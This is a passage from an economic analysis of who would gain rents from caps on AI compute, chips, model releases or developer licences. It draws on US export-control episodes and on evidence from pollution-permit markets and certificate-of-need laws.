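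Memory makers may now be taking some of the money that would otherwise go to Nvidia. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72 per cent in the following quarter. More expensive memory could be one reason, and the launch of a new generation of machines could be another. *Demand Is Twice Supply!* (Dong, 2026, in Chinese) reports that SK hynix's managers told investors that customers wanted more than twice as much as the company could supply. The managers also said that some customers were putting less memory in each AI processor so they could build more processors. Such substitution limits how much a supplier can charge.

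Owners of older chips have benefited too. The rental price of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose 22 per cent in the month to early September 2026, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour, according to *AI Chip Shortage Makes Even Nvidia's Old H100s Scarce* (Jeong 2026, in Korean). Chips normally lose value as newer ones come out, but companies that couldn't get enough new chips were renting old ones instead. Nebius, a cloud company, then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott 2026).

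However, rental prices are hard to measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that in mid-October the transaction price was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. These figures come from different sets of deals, so we can't tell from them whether the September rise lasted.

### Separating a shortage from a rule

None of these profits comes from a cap on AI. A cap could reduce them, because chips and memory would stop being scarce if the government allowed less computing than factories can supply.

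In the earlier case where factories can make only enough chips for 10 billion hours, suppliers collect the $20 billion even without a rule. A government cap of 8 billion hours then raises the value of the last hour to $6 and leaves suppliers with spare capacity. If they compete, the price they charge for an hour falls to $3 and each permit is worth $3, so permit holders collect $24 billion. Only $4 billion of this is additional rent, because the other $20 billion used to go to suppliers.

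The switch would take time. SK hynix has five-year contracts with 14 major customers. The contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, set price ranges and include deposits. If a cap cut demand for memory, those customers might have to keep paying high prices for a while, or pay for memory they couldn't use.

### A cap on frontier training

Other limits would make different things scarce. If the government required permits only for training frontier models, the permit holders would gain, unless a supplier could take the value from them. Companies without permits might also gain if they already owned strong models, because those models would take longer to become outdated. If a model earns its owner $4 billion a year and the permit requirement delays a better rival by a year, the delay is worth about $4 billion to the owner.

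Customers would lose by waiting longer for better models. Chip sellers would lose some orders for training, although during a chip shortage they could sell the same chips to companies that run models for customers. Researchers who can get more from each permitted training run could ask for higher pay, while demand might fall for people whose main skill is managing very large runs.

The owners of existing models would lose their advantage if customers could switch to a good downloadable model or a foreign service outside the cap, or if rivals could improve their older models with methods that didn't need a permit.

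### A cap on new chips

A limit on new chips would deliberately create a shortage like the one that has raised H100 rental prices in 2026. If the existing chips could supply 10 billion hours a year and nobody could add more, an hour would rent for $5 and the chips' owners, many of them cloud companies, would collect the $20 billion without needing permits. But a developer that had rented chips for three years at a fixed $3 an hour would keep the gain on those chips until its contract ended.

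Chip designers and manufacturers would lose sales. Nvidia would be especially exposed at first, because its supply commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. If those contracts stayed in force, Nvidia would have to pay for parts for chips it couldn't sell, while its suppliers would be protected for a time.

A chip seller could still earn more under a cap if it received the right to sell the limited number of new chips. Suppose that each year it sells chips that will supply 14 billion hours of computing. It charges $3 per hour supplied and its cost is $1, so its profit is $28 billion. The government then limits sales to 10 billion hours. If buyers hold the permits and the price stays at $3, profit falls to $20 billion. If the seller holds them and charges $5, profit rises to $40 billion. Export licences raise the same question of who gets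 the right to sell.

The gain to owners of existing chips could also shrink. Better software might let each chip do more work, which would lower the rental price of an hour of chip time, and smuggled chips would lower it too. Chips also break down as they age, so the owners would have fewer hours to rent out each year.

### A ceiling on research compute

Customers have the best chance of gaining from a ceiling on research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, described earlier, a company moves much of its computing from research to serving customers. Suppose that when developers use S billion hours of computing to serve customers, customers would pay 8 − 0.5S dollars for the last hour. If developers double S from 4 to 8, the price falls from $6 to $4. Developers' sales rise from $24 billion to $32 billion, but they give up research they had expected to be worth more to them.

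This assumes that developers keep using all their computing power. They might rent fewer chips. Chip owners would then lose income, chip makers would lose orders, and prices for customers would change little. A few large developers could also avoid competing with one another on price. Even if service became cheaper, customers might eventually be worse off, because the research that developers gave up would have produced better models.

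Staff could gain or lose under the ceiling. Employers would have less use for researchers whose experiments need a lot of compute, and more for those who can choose the most promising experiments in advance.

### A fixed number of developer licences

If the government licensed only a few companies to build frontier models, most of the rent would probably go to people who held those companies' shares when investors learned of the policy. The licence described earlier is worth $6 billion a year. If investors want a 10 per cent return, it adds about $60 billion to the company's value at once. Someone who buys shares the next day pays a price that already includes the licence's value, and so earns only an ordinary return. If the government later issues more licences, that buyer loses money without having received the windfall.

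Customers would probably pay more. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI companies currently keep prices low to grow quickly. Licensed companies would have less reason to do so if the government kept new competitors out. Employees with shares would gain alongside other owners, but those without might lose because fewer companies would be bidding for their skills.

Licensed developers might still have to share the rent. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists computing, data, models and product distribution as points where large technology companies can use their control against competitors. A company that controlled the main route to customers, such as a popular operating system or office program, could ask for a large share of a licensed developer's profit. A government could also keep developers from collecting the rent by issuing more licences or limiting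 what licence holders charge.

### When companies own parts of one another

Companies along the AI supply chain often own parts of one another, though all the examples above treat them as separate. Jing, who formerly worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes Nvidia's investments in the developers OpenAI and xAI and in CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. ASML owns part of Mistral, a French developer. Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud as its main training partner. The FTC found that Amazon and Microsoft in effect tied their investments in Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, to spending on their own clouds.

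A company with such a stake can collect rent both by charging the developer more and by owning part of the developer's profit. Suppose the dominant chip seller owns 20 per cent of every developer. Raising its price from $3 to $5 takes $20 billion from them, but its share of their profit falls by $4 billion. Its net gain is $16 billion, so it has somewhat less reason to raise the price. If the developers keep the permits' value instead, the seller still gets a fifth of it through its shares.

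A chip seller with a stake in only some developers could profit by giving them scarce chips sooner or at a lower price than their competitors. Jing says there is no public evidence that Nvidia has done this, but argues that its duty to shareholders would require it to. That seems too strong, because favouring some customers would also risk lawsuits and push others towards different suppliers. But a limit on new chips would make favouritism more valuable, since a developer that Nvidia turned away would have fewer alternative suppliers.

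Competitors also supply one another. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to a $45 billion deal to buy computing from SpaceX, which sells a rival model because its owner, Elon Musk, had merged xAI into it. If a cap gave Anthropic valuable permits, SpaceX might be able to take part of their value by raising its price when the contract was renewed. SpaceX would also have less reason to compete hard with Anthropic's models, because Anthropic's success would bring it revenue.

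Agreements like these can also spread losses. Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave fails to sell. If a limit on AI left some of CoreWeave's chips idle, Nvidia would have to pay for the unused capacity of chips it had already sold.

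## What do the limits already placed on AI chips and models show?

Since 2025, the US government has written quotas for chip exports, charged for permission to sell chips to China and held up the release of some frontier models, though it hasn't capped AI computing. Each policy gave, or would have given, some companies a right that others lacked. We can learn less from them about the size of rents than from Europe's carbon market, because the limits were short-lived or never took effect, and there was no similar group of unaffected companies for comparison.

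### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls American exports, issued a rule known as the AI Diffusion Framework. It divided the world into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy as many advanced chips as they liked for use in those countries. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get almost none. Every other country, including India, Poland and Yemen, was in a middle tier and had a quota.

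BIS set the quotas in units of processing power. A chip's score is its advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, calculate an H100's score as 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), allows each middle-tier country a total of 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. The table gives the main limits in H100s, rounded.

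| Buyer | Limit in middle-tier countries |
| --- | --- |
| Small buyer | 1,700 a year without a licence, outside the national quota |
| All other unapproved buyers in one country | 50,000 in total, or 100,000 if their government signed a security agreement with the United States |
| Company approved for one country | 100,000 there by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 |
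| Company approved worldwide | 7 per cent of its own total computing in any one country, and 25 per cent in all of them together |

Only companies from top-tier countries could get worldwide approval, and American ones had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. Chips that went to approved companies didn't count towards a country's quota.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the cost of a country's quota of 50,000 chips at only about $1.25 billion. About 13,200 of Nvidia's next generation of chips would have provided the same processing power, and Patel and colleagues pointed out that one cloud company could use up the whole quota with a single installation of that size. BIS would then have refused further licences until it set new quotas. Permission to import chips would therefore have been scarce in countries with big plans for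 data centres, and CSIS expected the quota to go to whoever applied first.

Approved companies could get round this. A cloud company with 2 million H100s worldwide could have put 140,000 of them in Malaysia, nearly three times what all the unapproved buyers there could share. A company with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there. In effect, the rule gave out rights according to company size, much as grandfathering would, except that these rights would have kept growing with the company.

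Patel and colleagues called the result "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Those companies already had most of their computing in the United States and allied countries, so the percentage limits left them room to expand elsewhere. CSIS describes how they might have profited. A Malaysian firm that had borrowed heavily to build a data centre and then couldn't get chips for it would still owe loan payments, so it would probably lease the building to an approved American company. With fewer possible tenants, it would presumably accept a lower rent.

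Some large American companies would not have benefited. Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, was likely to exceed the 7 per cent limit there, and Microsoft was close to it. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, who had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, would have found small purchases easier.

The Biden administration gave security reasons for favouring approved companies. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule would make smuggling harder and keep frontier training in the United States, while letting trustworthy companies expand quickly. A rule can serve those purposes and still create a rent for the companies that qualify.

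Nvidia, which stood to lose sales and would have held none of the valuable approvals, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft and Oracle also criticised it. Microsoft's objection is some evidence that the rule was not written for its benefit, though a company can lose business overall and still gain on its rivals.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on companies and the offence to dozens of countries in the middle tier. PBS's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* says the decision followed complaints from the technology industry and foreign governments. CSIS had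 thought it more likely than not that Trump would keep and extend the rule. Anyone who bought shares in a favoured cloud company on that forecast would have paid for an advantage that lasted less than four months.

So all the claims about winners and losers are forecasts. The rule may have had some effect before May, because chips shipped after 13 January would have counted towards the quotas, which gave companies a reason to change their orders. But we can't tell from chip sales in those months what the approvals would have been worth, because global demand for chips was changing at the same time and there was no comparable set of middle-tier countries without quotas.

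### Paying for permission to sell to China

China was outside the quota system, and the Trump administration dealt with it separately. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. By late 2025 the government was also allowing vetted Chinese customers to buy the H200, a more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

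Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the second figure to members of Congress in December 2026. He testified that Trump had asked for 50 per cent, Huang had suggested 15, and Trump had decided on 25, which Huang accepted (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

This is much like selling a licence, because the government forbids something and then takes payment for an exception. The payment can be large compared with the profit. Nvidia's gross margin across all its products is about 75 per cent, so if its Chinese sales earned the same, $100 of chips would cost $25 to make and leave $75. A 15 per cent share of revenue takes a fifth of that $75, a 25 per cent share takes a third, and a 50 per cent share would have taken two-thirds. Even at 50 per cent, Nvidia would have kept $25, so the sale would have been worth making unless the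 same factory capacity and memory could go into more profitable chips.

Nvidia could try to pass the fee on to its Chinese customers, but it might not succeed. If demand follows a straight line, as in the chip-hour market, a monopolist with these costs would respond to a 25 per cent fee by raising its price only about 4 per cent, and nearly all of the fee would come out of its profit.

The president bargained over the 25 per cent rate with the head of one company, so there were no rival bids, as there would be in an open auction, to show whether it was high or low. Nvidia also pays only when it sells a chip, whereas the winner of an ordinary auction pays for the right whether or not it proves useful. Officials still decided which customers could buy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge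 of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

The arrangement is open to legal objections. The US Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo instead of the services exporters received. A share of revenue looks similar. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids the government to charge a fee for considering export licence applications. The government could reply that Nvidia agreed to pay, or that the chips are made in Taiwan. Its legal position would be stronger if it collected the money as a duty when chips entered the United States, because the constitutional ban covers only exports. Nvidia would be an obvious company to bring a case, but it accepted the deal and could lose its licences if it sued.

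Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected on other grounds, saying the government shouldn't gamble with national security to raise revenue. Huang estimated that the Chinese market, which Nvidia had left, was worth about $100 billion a year. A government entitled to a quarter of that would have a strong financial reason to approve more exports.

In practice, it has collected far less. Files that a House committee released in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. But *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes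 the H200. That was about 2 per cent of its revenue. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds that the company's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China.

If the 25 per cent share applied to all $2.4 billion, the government was due about $600 million. The approved H200s would have sold for $14.5 billion at $25,000 each, CSIS's rough price for an H100 in early 2025, so most of the permissions seem to have gone unused.

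One reason is that China has its own controls. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese companies with American allowances, apparently of up to 100,000 chips each, also needed import licences from their own government. Because a buyer needs both permissions, an additional American licence is worth little or nothing once the Chinese one is harder to get. James also argues that the H200 came too late, because Chinese chip makers had already taken over the market. Those chip makers may have gained more from the restrictions than anyone who held an American licence.

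Nvidia clearly gained something compared with a complete ban, and Huang called the opportunity "a big gift". It is much harder to say how many sales the fee prevented, because Nvidia had no similar chip it could sell to China without a fee, and the Chinese government was deciding on imports during the same months.

### Executive Order 14409

The American government considered limiting the release of AI models in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. An early draft of an executive order included a mandatory 90-day review of frontier models before release. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he feared that the order would reduce America's advantage in AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409.

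The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of AI models. The agencies would create a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together, and they could include companies that run critical infrastructure. The public might have to wait longer than 30 days, because the partners would get the model first.

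The administration describes this as cooperation with an industry it doesn't want to burden with regulation. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes a voluntary system without licensing, and warns that it could have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

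Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says the department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, and that Anthropic withdrew both because it couldn't reliably do so. Divergent Compute's *OPEC for Tokens?*, from a newsletter on the economics of computing, says instead that the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access worldwide, and that access began to return on 1 July.

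OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed on 26 June. OpenAI had planned to release it to everyone, but at the government's request it first gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared the model for general release on 8 July, according to a news report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

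The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. The government now influences what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The center adds that the action against Mythos may have been justified. It worries most that a president could use unpublished rules to hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but didn't publish it.

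Reddy argues that the review itself puts pressure on developers to take part. Because the test is classified, a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Early access is also valuable to the partners who receive it, and a developer that stays out may lose influence over who those partners are. Reddy acknowledges that a developer could still refuse to take part, but thinks this unlikely after Anthropic's experience.

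The critics are right that permission mattered in June, but the government's power didn't come from the order, whose review didn't exist yet. Officials used export controls against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI, and they could have done both without the order. "Licensing in practice" is a fair description of those few weeks. Whether it also describes the finished framework depends on what happens to a developer that refuses, and nobody outside the government and the companies can tell because the document is unpublished. Congress could write clearer rules, but the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills that the Center for American Progress calls an early attempt, was still not law in early December 2026.

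Permission to release a model early was scarce, and officials granted it case by case, free of charge. The likely winners were companies already selling competing models and the partners who got early access. Their gains were probably modest. For the owner of a rival model earning $4 billion a year, as in the earlier example, the 12 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its clearance would be worth about $130 million. OpenAI may have gained some of Anthropic's customers in June and then lost other customers during its own delay.

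Divergent Compute goes much further, comparing the review to the oil producers' cartel OPEC because slower releases support the price of models already on the market. It says the price of a given level of AI capability used to fall about 50-fold a year but fell only 6 per cent in roughly the first half of 2026. It lists the government's new control over releases as one of several possible causes.

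Government delays to model releases are unlikely to be the main reason prices fell slowly. The government didn't hold up a release until June, so it can't have caused the slow falls in the first five months of the year. Also, if every model reaches the market a month late, customers stay a month behind, but prices fall as fast as before after the first month. If prices were falling 50-fold a year, a month's delay would leave them about 39 per cent higher than without it. That would be a serious cost to customers, but five months at that rate would still have cut prices by about 80 per cent.

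The release dates don't show who gained, either. OpenAI might have started with a limited group anyway, and Anthropic might have had to pause Mythos for its own security reasons. No equally capable American model came out in the same weeks without government involvement, so we can't see how quickly customers would have moved to one. And because both companies are leading developers, we can't learn much from their experience about how a small company would cope with the same review.

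## How can a permit or licence keep new firms out?

In theory, free permits may give incumbents (firms already in the market when a rule begins) no advantage in competing for customers, even if later entrants have to buy theirs. Free permits make an incumbent richer, but they don't make an entrant's costs any higher than the incumbent's. This theory has held up fairly well in pollution markets, although economists have mostly tested it on firms that were already in the market. There is stronger evidence that licences and expensive approval procedures reduce entry.

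### Why free permits might make no difference

Suppose the government gives free permits to an incumbent in the chip-hour market and none to an entrant. Chip time costs both firms $3 an hour, and a permit for one hour sells for $2. The incumbent's best remaining job is worth $4.50 an hour, and the entrant has one worth $5.50. The incumbent would make $1.50 an hour by doing the job, but it can make $2 by selling the permit. The entrant can pay the $2 and still make 50 cents. The incumbent therefore sells the permit to the entrant.

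In simplified form, a firm's profit is

π = R(h) + p(A − h)

where h is the number of hours it uses, R(h) is what it earns from them before paying for permits, p is the permit price and A is the number of permits it received free. Using one more hour adds to R and costs p, whatever A is. The free permits add pA to profit in the same way that a gift of cash would. An incumbent could spend that cash on undercutting the entrant, but it would lose as much on each sale as it would have lost without the gift.

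In *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, Hahn and Stavins (2012) use the term "independence property" to mean that the final allocation of permits doesn't depend on the initial one. This property lets legislators hand out permits to win support for a cap without raising its cost to society as a whole. It also means that grandfathering, which gives permits to existing firms, needn't protect those firms from competition.

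### Tests in Los Angeles and Europe

The independence property is hard to test because governments usually give more permits to firms that pollute more. The Los Angeles market for nitrogen oxide permits offered an unusual chance to test it. The market opened in 1994 with 392 facilities, most of them factories, and gave them fewer free permits each year. To stop everyone from trading at the same time, the regulator randomly assigned each facility to one of two annual cycles, with the yearly cut in either January or July. Facilities in the July group therefore had more permits from January to June than similar facilities in the January group.

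Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, used this difference, which they put at about 13 per cent. In an ordinary comparison of permits and emissions from 1994 to 2003, they found that a facility with 10 per cent more permits emitted 4–5 per cent more. The relationship disappeared when they used only the random part of the difference. Their main estimate was that 10 per cent more permits reduced emissions by about 4 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

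The result is imprecise. In the main estimate, the 95 per cent range runs from a fall in emissions of almost 10 per cent to a rise of about 1 per cent. In another estimate, which controlled for fuel prices, wages and permit prices, the range extends to a rise of about 6 per cent, so a substantial effect remains possible. *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL of the version published in 2013, likewise describes the findings as supporting the theory but not proving it.

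The random assignment also affected only the timing of a facility's permits, not the total it received over the life of the programme, so Fowlie and Perloff couldn't test whether a bigger total led anyone to build or close a plant. Permits were plentiful at first, and total emissions probably didn't reach the cap until 1998 or 1999.

European power companies faced a larger change in 2013, when most of them lost the free permits described earlier. Eight countries could still give their producers a substantial number. *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan, 2023) compares coal and gas producers in the two groups between 2009 and 2017. Those that lost free permits bought more permits and didn't significantly change their emissions. Small producers may have been an exception, perhaps because trading was more costly or difficult for them, but they accounted for very little of the sector's pollution.

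The exception is doubtful. Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, generally confirmed the main result but mostly failed to find the effect on small producers. When they changed the definition of which firms had lost their permits, the sign of the estimate reversed in most of their regressions, so the main result also calls for some caution.

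Both studies are about firms that already had plants, and emissions from those plants don't show how many other companies considered building one and gave up. Fowlie and Perloff included only facilities that had received free permits, which excludes every company that arrived after the market opened. Newcomers in Los Angeles had to buy permits, except for some clean, job-creating firms that could draw on a special reserve.

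### When closing means losing the permits

The independence property assumes that a firm can stop production and still sell its permits. But the European Union's 2009 revision of its carbon market ended free permits for closed plants, unless the owner could show that production would resume within a reasonable time.

A rule that takes free permits away from firms that close can keep an inefficient incumbent in business. Suppose an old AI developer receives 1 billion free permits a year, worth $2 billion. Its business makes $1 billion a year in cash, but only because it doesn't pay for permits. If it could keep the permits after closing, it would close and sell them for $2 billion a year. Under the rule it would lose them, so it stays open to keep making $1 billion. An entrant that could make better use of those 1 billion hours has to find permits elsewhere.

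The EU partly compensated for this by also giving free permits to newcomers. The same revision reserved 5 per cent of all permits for new entrants between 2013 and 2020, although new plants got no free permits for generating electricity. A reserve makes entry cheaper, but someone has to decide who counts as new and how many permits each newcomer needs. An AI company may use several times as much computing as it did a year before, so a reserve based on typical growth could run out quickly.

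### Borrowing and trading

An entrant also needs money before it has customers. Suppose it has to buy permits a year before it gets paid and borrows at 15 per cent, while an incumbent can raise money at 8 per cent. A $2 permit then costs the entrant $2.30. The incumbent, which could have sold the permit and invested the $2, gives up $2.16 by using it. The 14-cent difference is less than 3 per cent of the total cost of an hour.

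That is a small handicap, but it grows if permits last longer. An entrant that needs 500 million permits a year has to raise $1 billion for a one-year supply. If the government issued permits only in ten-year blocks, the entrant might need close to $10 billion, and some lenders would refuse to lend that much at any interest rate. A market where companies can rent permits for a year at a time would mostly solve this.

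Trading costs were modest in Los Angeles. Brokers initially charged $150 a trade plus 3.5 per cent of its value, and traders later put the total cost at 1 to 3 per cent of the trade's value. An American appeals court nevertheless suggested in 2008 that trading costs were unlikely to be small enough for the independence property to hold, meaning that the initial allocation of permits would not affect who ends up holding them.

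An unreliable supply of permits is probably a bigger risk for an entrant than the fee. Customers repeatedly sued one of the main Los Angeles brokers for failing to deliver permits they had paid for. During California's electricity crisis, several facilities couldn't get enough permits to cover their emissions. An incumbent with free permits could keep most of its plant running through such a shortage, while an entrant that depended on buying them might have to shut down.

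### A large holder can raise the price

So far, no firm in these examples has been big enough to influence the permit price. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, worked out that a firm that is big enough will sell fewer permits to get a higher price, as any large seller would.

Suppose a large AI company did 80 per cent of past computing and therefore receives 8 billion of the 10 billion permits. Young companies receive the other 2 billion. They have since grown, and in a competitive market they would buy 3 billion more permits at $2 each and use half of all the hours. The large company does better by selling them only 2 billion. The table shows the result. Surplus means what a company's computing is worth to it, minus the $3 cost of each hour, plus any money it receives for permits and minus any it pays for them.

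| | Competitive permit market | Large company limits its sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permits the large company sells (billions) | 3 | 2 |
| Price of a permit | $2 | $3 |
| Hours the young companies use (billions) | 5 | 4 |
| Large company's surplus ($ billions) | 28.5 | 30 |
| Young companies' surplus ($ billions) | 16.5 | 14 |

The large company earns $6 billion from permits either way, but in the second case it has another billion hours for its own use. The young companies lose more than the large company gains, so society is $1 billion worse off.

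In this model, the large company has no reason to manipulate the price if it receives exactly the 5 billion permits it would use in a competitive market. If it received fewer, it would need to buy permits and would try to push the price down. A regulator would have to know the right number in advance and keep adjusting it. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, points out that regulators rarely know enough to do this and that politics would stop them from constantly adjusting the allocation.

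A large initial gift of permits is more dangerous when firms can save permits for later years. In Montero's numerical example, the regulator issues extra permits at the start, which one large polluter and many small ones can store. If the large firm gets all the extra permits, the initial price is 55 per cent above the competitive level and the total cost of cutting pollution is 28 per cent higher. If it has to buy them all, the total cost is only 7 per cent higher. A large seller can keep the price up by releasing its permits gradually, but a large buyer finds it hard to hold the price down because sellers know it will need more later, so they wait.

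### Buying permits to starve rivals

A large firm might also want permits that it doesn't need. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a firm can drive competitors out by raising their costs instead of cutting its own prices. One way is to buy up something they need, which Salop (2005), in *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers*, calls overbuying. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, applied the idea to permits. Hahn had assumed that firms take the price of their products as given, so his large firm cares only about what it pays or receives for permits. A large firm that also competes with the other permit holders for customers has a second reason to keep permits from them.

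This strategy costs money. Suppose the large AI company already uses all 5 billion of its permits and buys another billion from the young companies. The young companies are left with 4 billion, and the permit price rises to $3, so the purchase costs $3 billion. If the large company leaves the extra permits unused, it needs more than $3 billion in extra profit from its customers to gain from the purchase. If it uses them, the additional computing is worth about $1.5 billion after the cost of chip time, so it needs more than $1.5 billion in extra profit.

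Those could be reasonable prices for holding back a dangerous competitor. But other incumbents would benefit without paying, and with permits that expire every year, the company would have to repeat the purchase annually. Entrants might also find a way to do more with fewer chip-hours.

Montero doubts that investigators could recognise permit hoarding from trading records alone. A firm with power over its product market has an incentive to withhold permits from its rivals, but it also tends to produce less, so it needs fewer permits itself and has more to sell. In his numerical example, the two effects cancel out exactly, so the large firm trades the same number of permits as it would under competition, even though permit and product prices are both higher. The exact cancellation depends on the numbers he chose, but the example shows why neither a large purchase nor a normal level of trading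 is enough to tell whether a firm is hoarding permits.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people will try to use permits to keep competitors out. In *Strategic Manipulation of Pollution Permit Markets* (1995), participants played one dominant firm and several small ones that competed in both the permit and product markets. The dominant firms repeatedly used permits inefficiently to shut out rivals. However, the experimenters designed a market in which this strategy could be profitable, so we can't tell from their results how often real markets are like that.

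Evidence from real markets is limited. The American sulphur dioxide market is a good place to look for market power, because four companies received 43 per cent of the permits for 1995 to 1999. According to Montero's survey, total emissions roughly followed the path expected under competition, and the four companies bought heavily from 2000 on instead of restricting their sales. Some of the large buyers also sold many permits, which would make little sense for a company trying to hold the price down. This is not a formal test, because no one had compared permit prices with each firm's cost of cutting emissions.

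There is more reason for suspicion in the Los Angeles market. Electricity producers had received nearly a quarter of the permits there. The economists Kolstad and Wolak, whose work Montero reviews, concluded that in 2000 and 2001 the producers used high permit prices to justify charging more for power. Montero considers this different from raising rivals' costs. The strategy worked because regulators might later ask the producers to justify their bids, and the producers didn't need to hold a large share of the permits to use it.

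### When nobody may trade

If companies can't trade permits, the independence property fails completely. A company keeps whatever permits the government gives it, and one that gets none has to stay out of the market, no matter how much it could earn. A licence issued to a whole firm has the same effect. An entrant could still buy a licensed company, but the price would include the value of the licence, and competition authorities might object.

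American states have used certificate-of-need laws in health care since the 1960s. Under these laws, a company that wants to open a facility or buy certain expensive equipment must first persuade officials that the area needs it. Existing hospitals can usually argue against the application. Congress pushed states to adopt these laws in 1974 and withdrew the pressure in the 1980s. Some states then repealed their laws while others kept them, so economists can compare the two groups.

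*Are Certificate-of-Need Laws Barriers to Entry?* (Stratmann and Baker, 2016) looks at medical scans, which patients can get in hospitals or independent clinics. In states that required a certificate for the scanners, providers other than hospitals carried out 34 per cent fewer MRI scans, 44 per cent fewer CT scans and 65 per cent fewer PET scans. Hospitals showed no clear difference. One would expect this pattern if the laws mainly kept out newcomers.

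Stratmann and Koopman (2016) found in *Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care* that states with certificate-of-need programmes had about 30 per cent fewer hospitals per person. States that also required certificates for outpatient surgery centres had 14 per cent fewer of those. The paper comes from the Mercatus Center, which generally favours less regulation. States that kept their laws may differ from the others in ways that also affect the number of hospitals, such as how spread out their populations are. The 30 per cent figure seems too large for the laws alone to explain, because many American hospitals are older than the laws.

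A repeal gives somewhat better evidence because it allows a comparison within one state. Pennsylvania's law had kept some hospitals out of heart surgery, and more began to offer it after the state let the law lapse in 1996. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010), in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, found that the new programmes shifted operations towards better surgeons. But they estimated an overall benefit close to zero after counting the cost of setting up the programmes.

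A licence to build frontier AI would most resemble these laws if the government issued a fixed number of licences, or if officials asked whether the country needed another developer. Incumbents would then have a reason to say that the country didn't need one. If everyone who met a safety standard could get a licence, the number of firms would depend on how many could afford to meet it.

### The fixed cost of compliance

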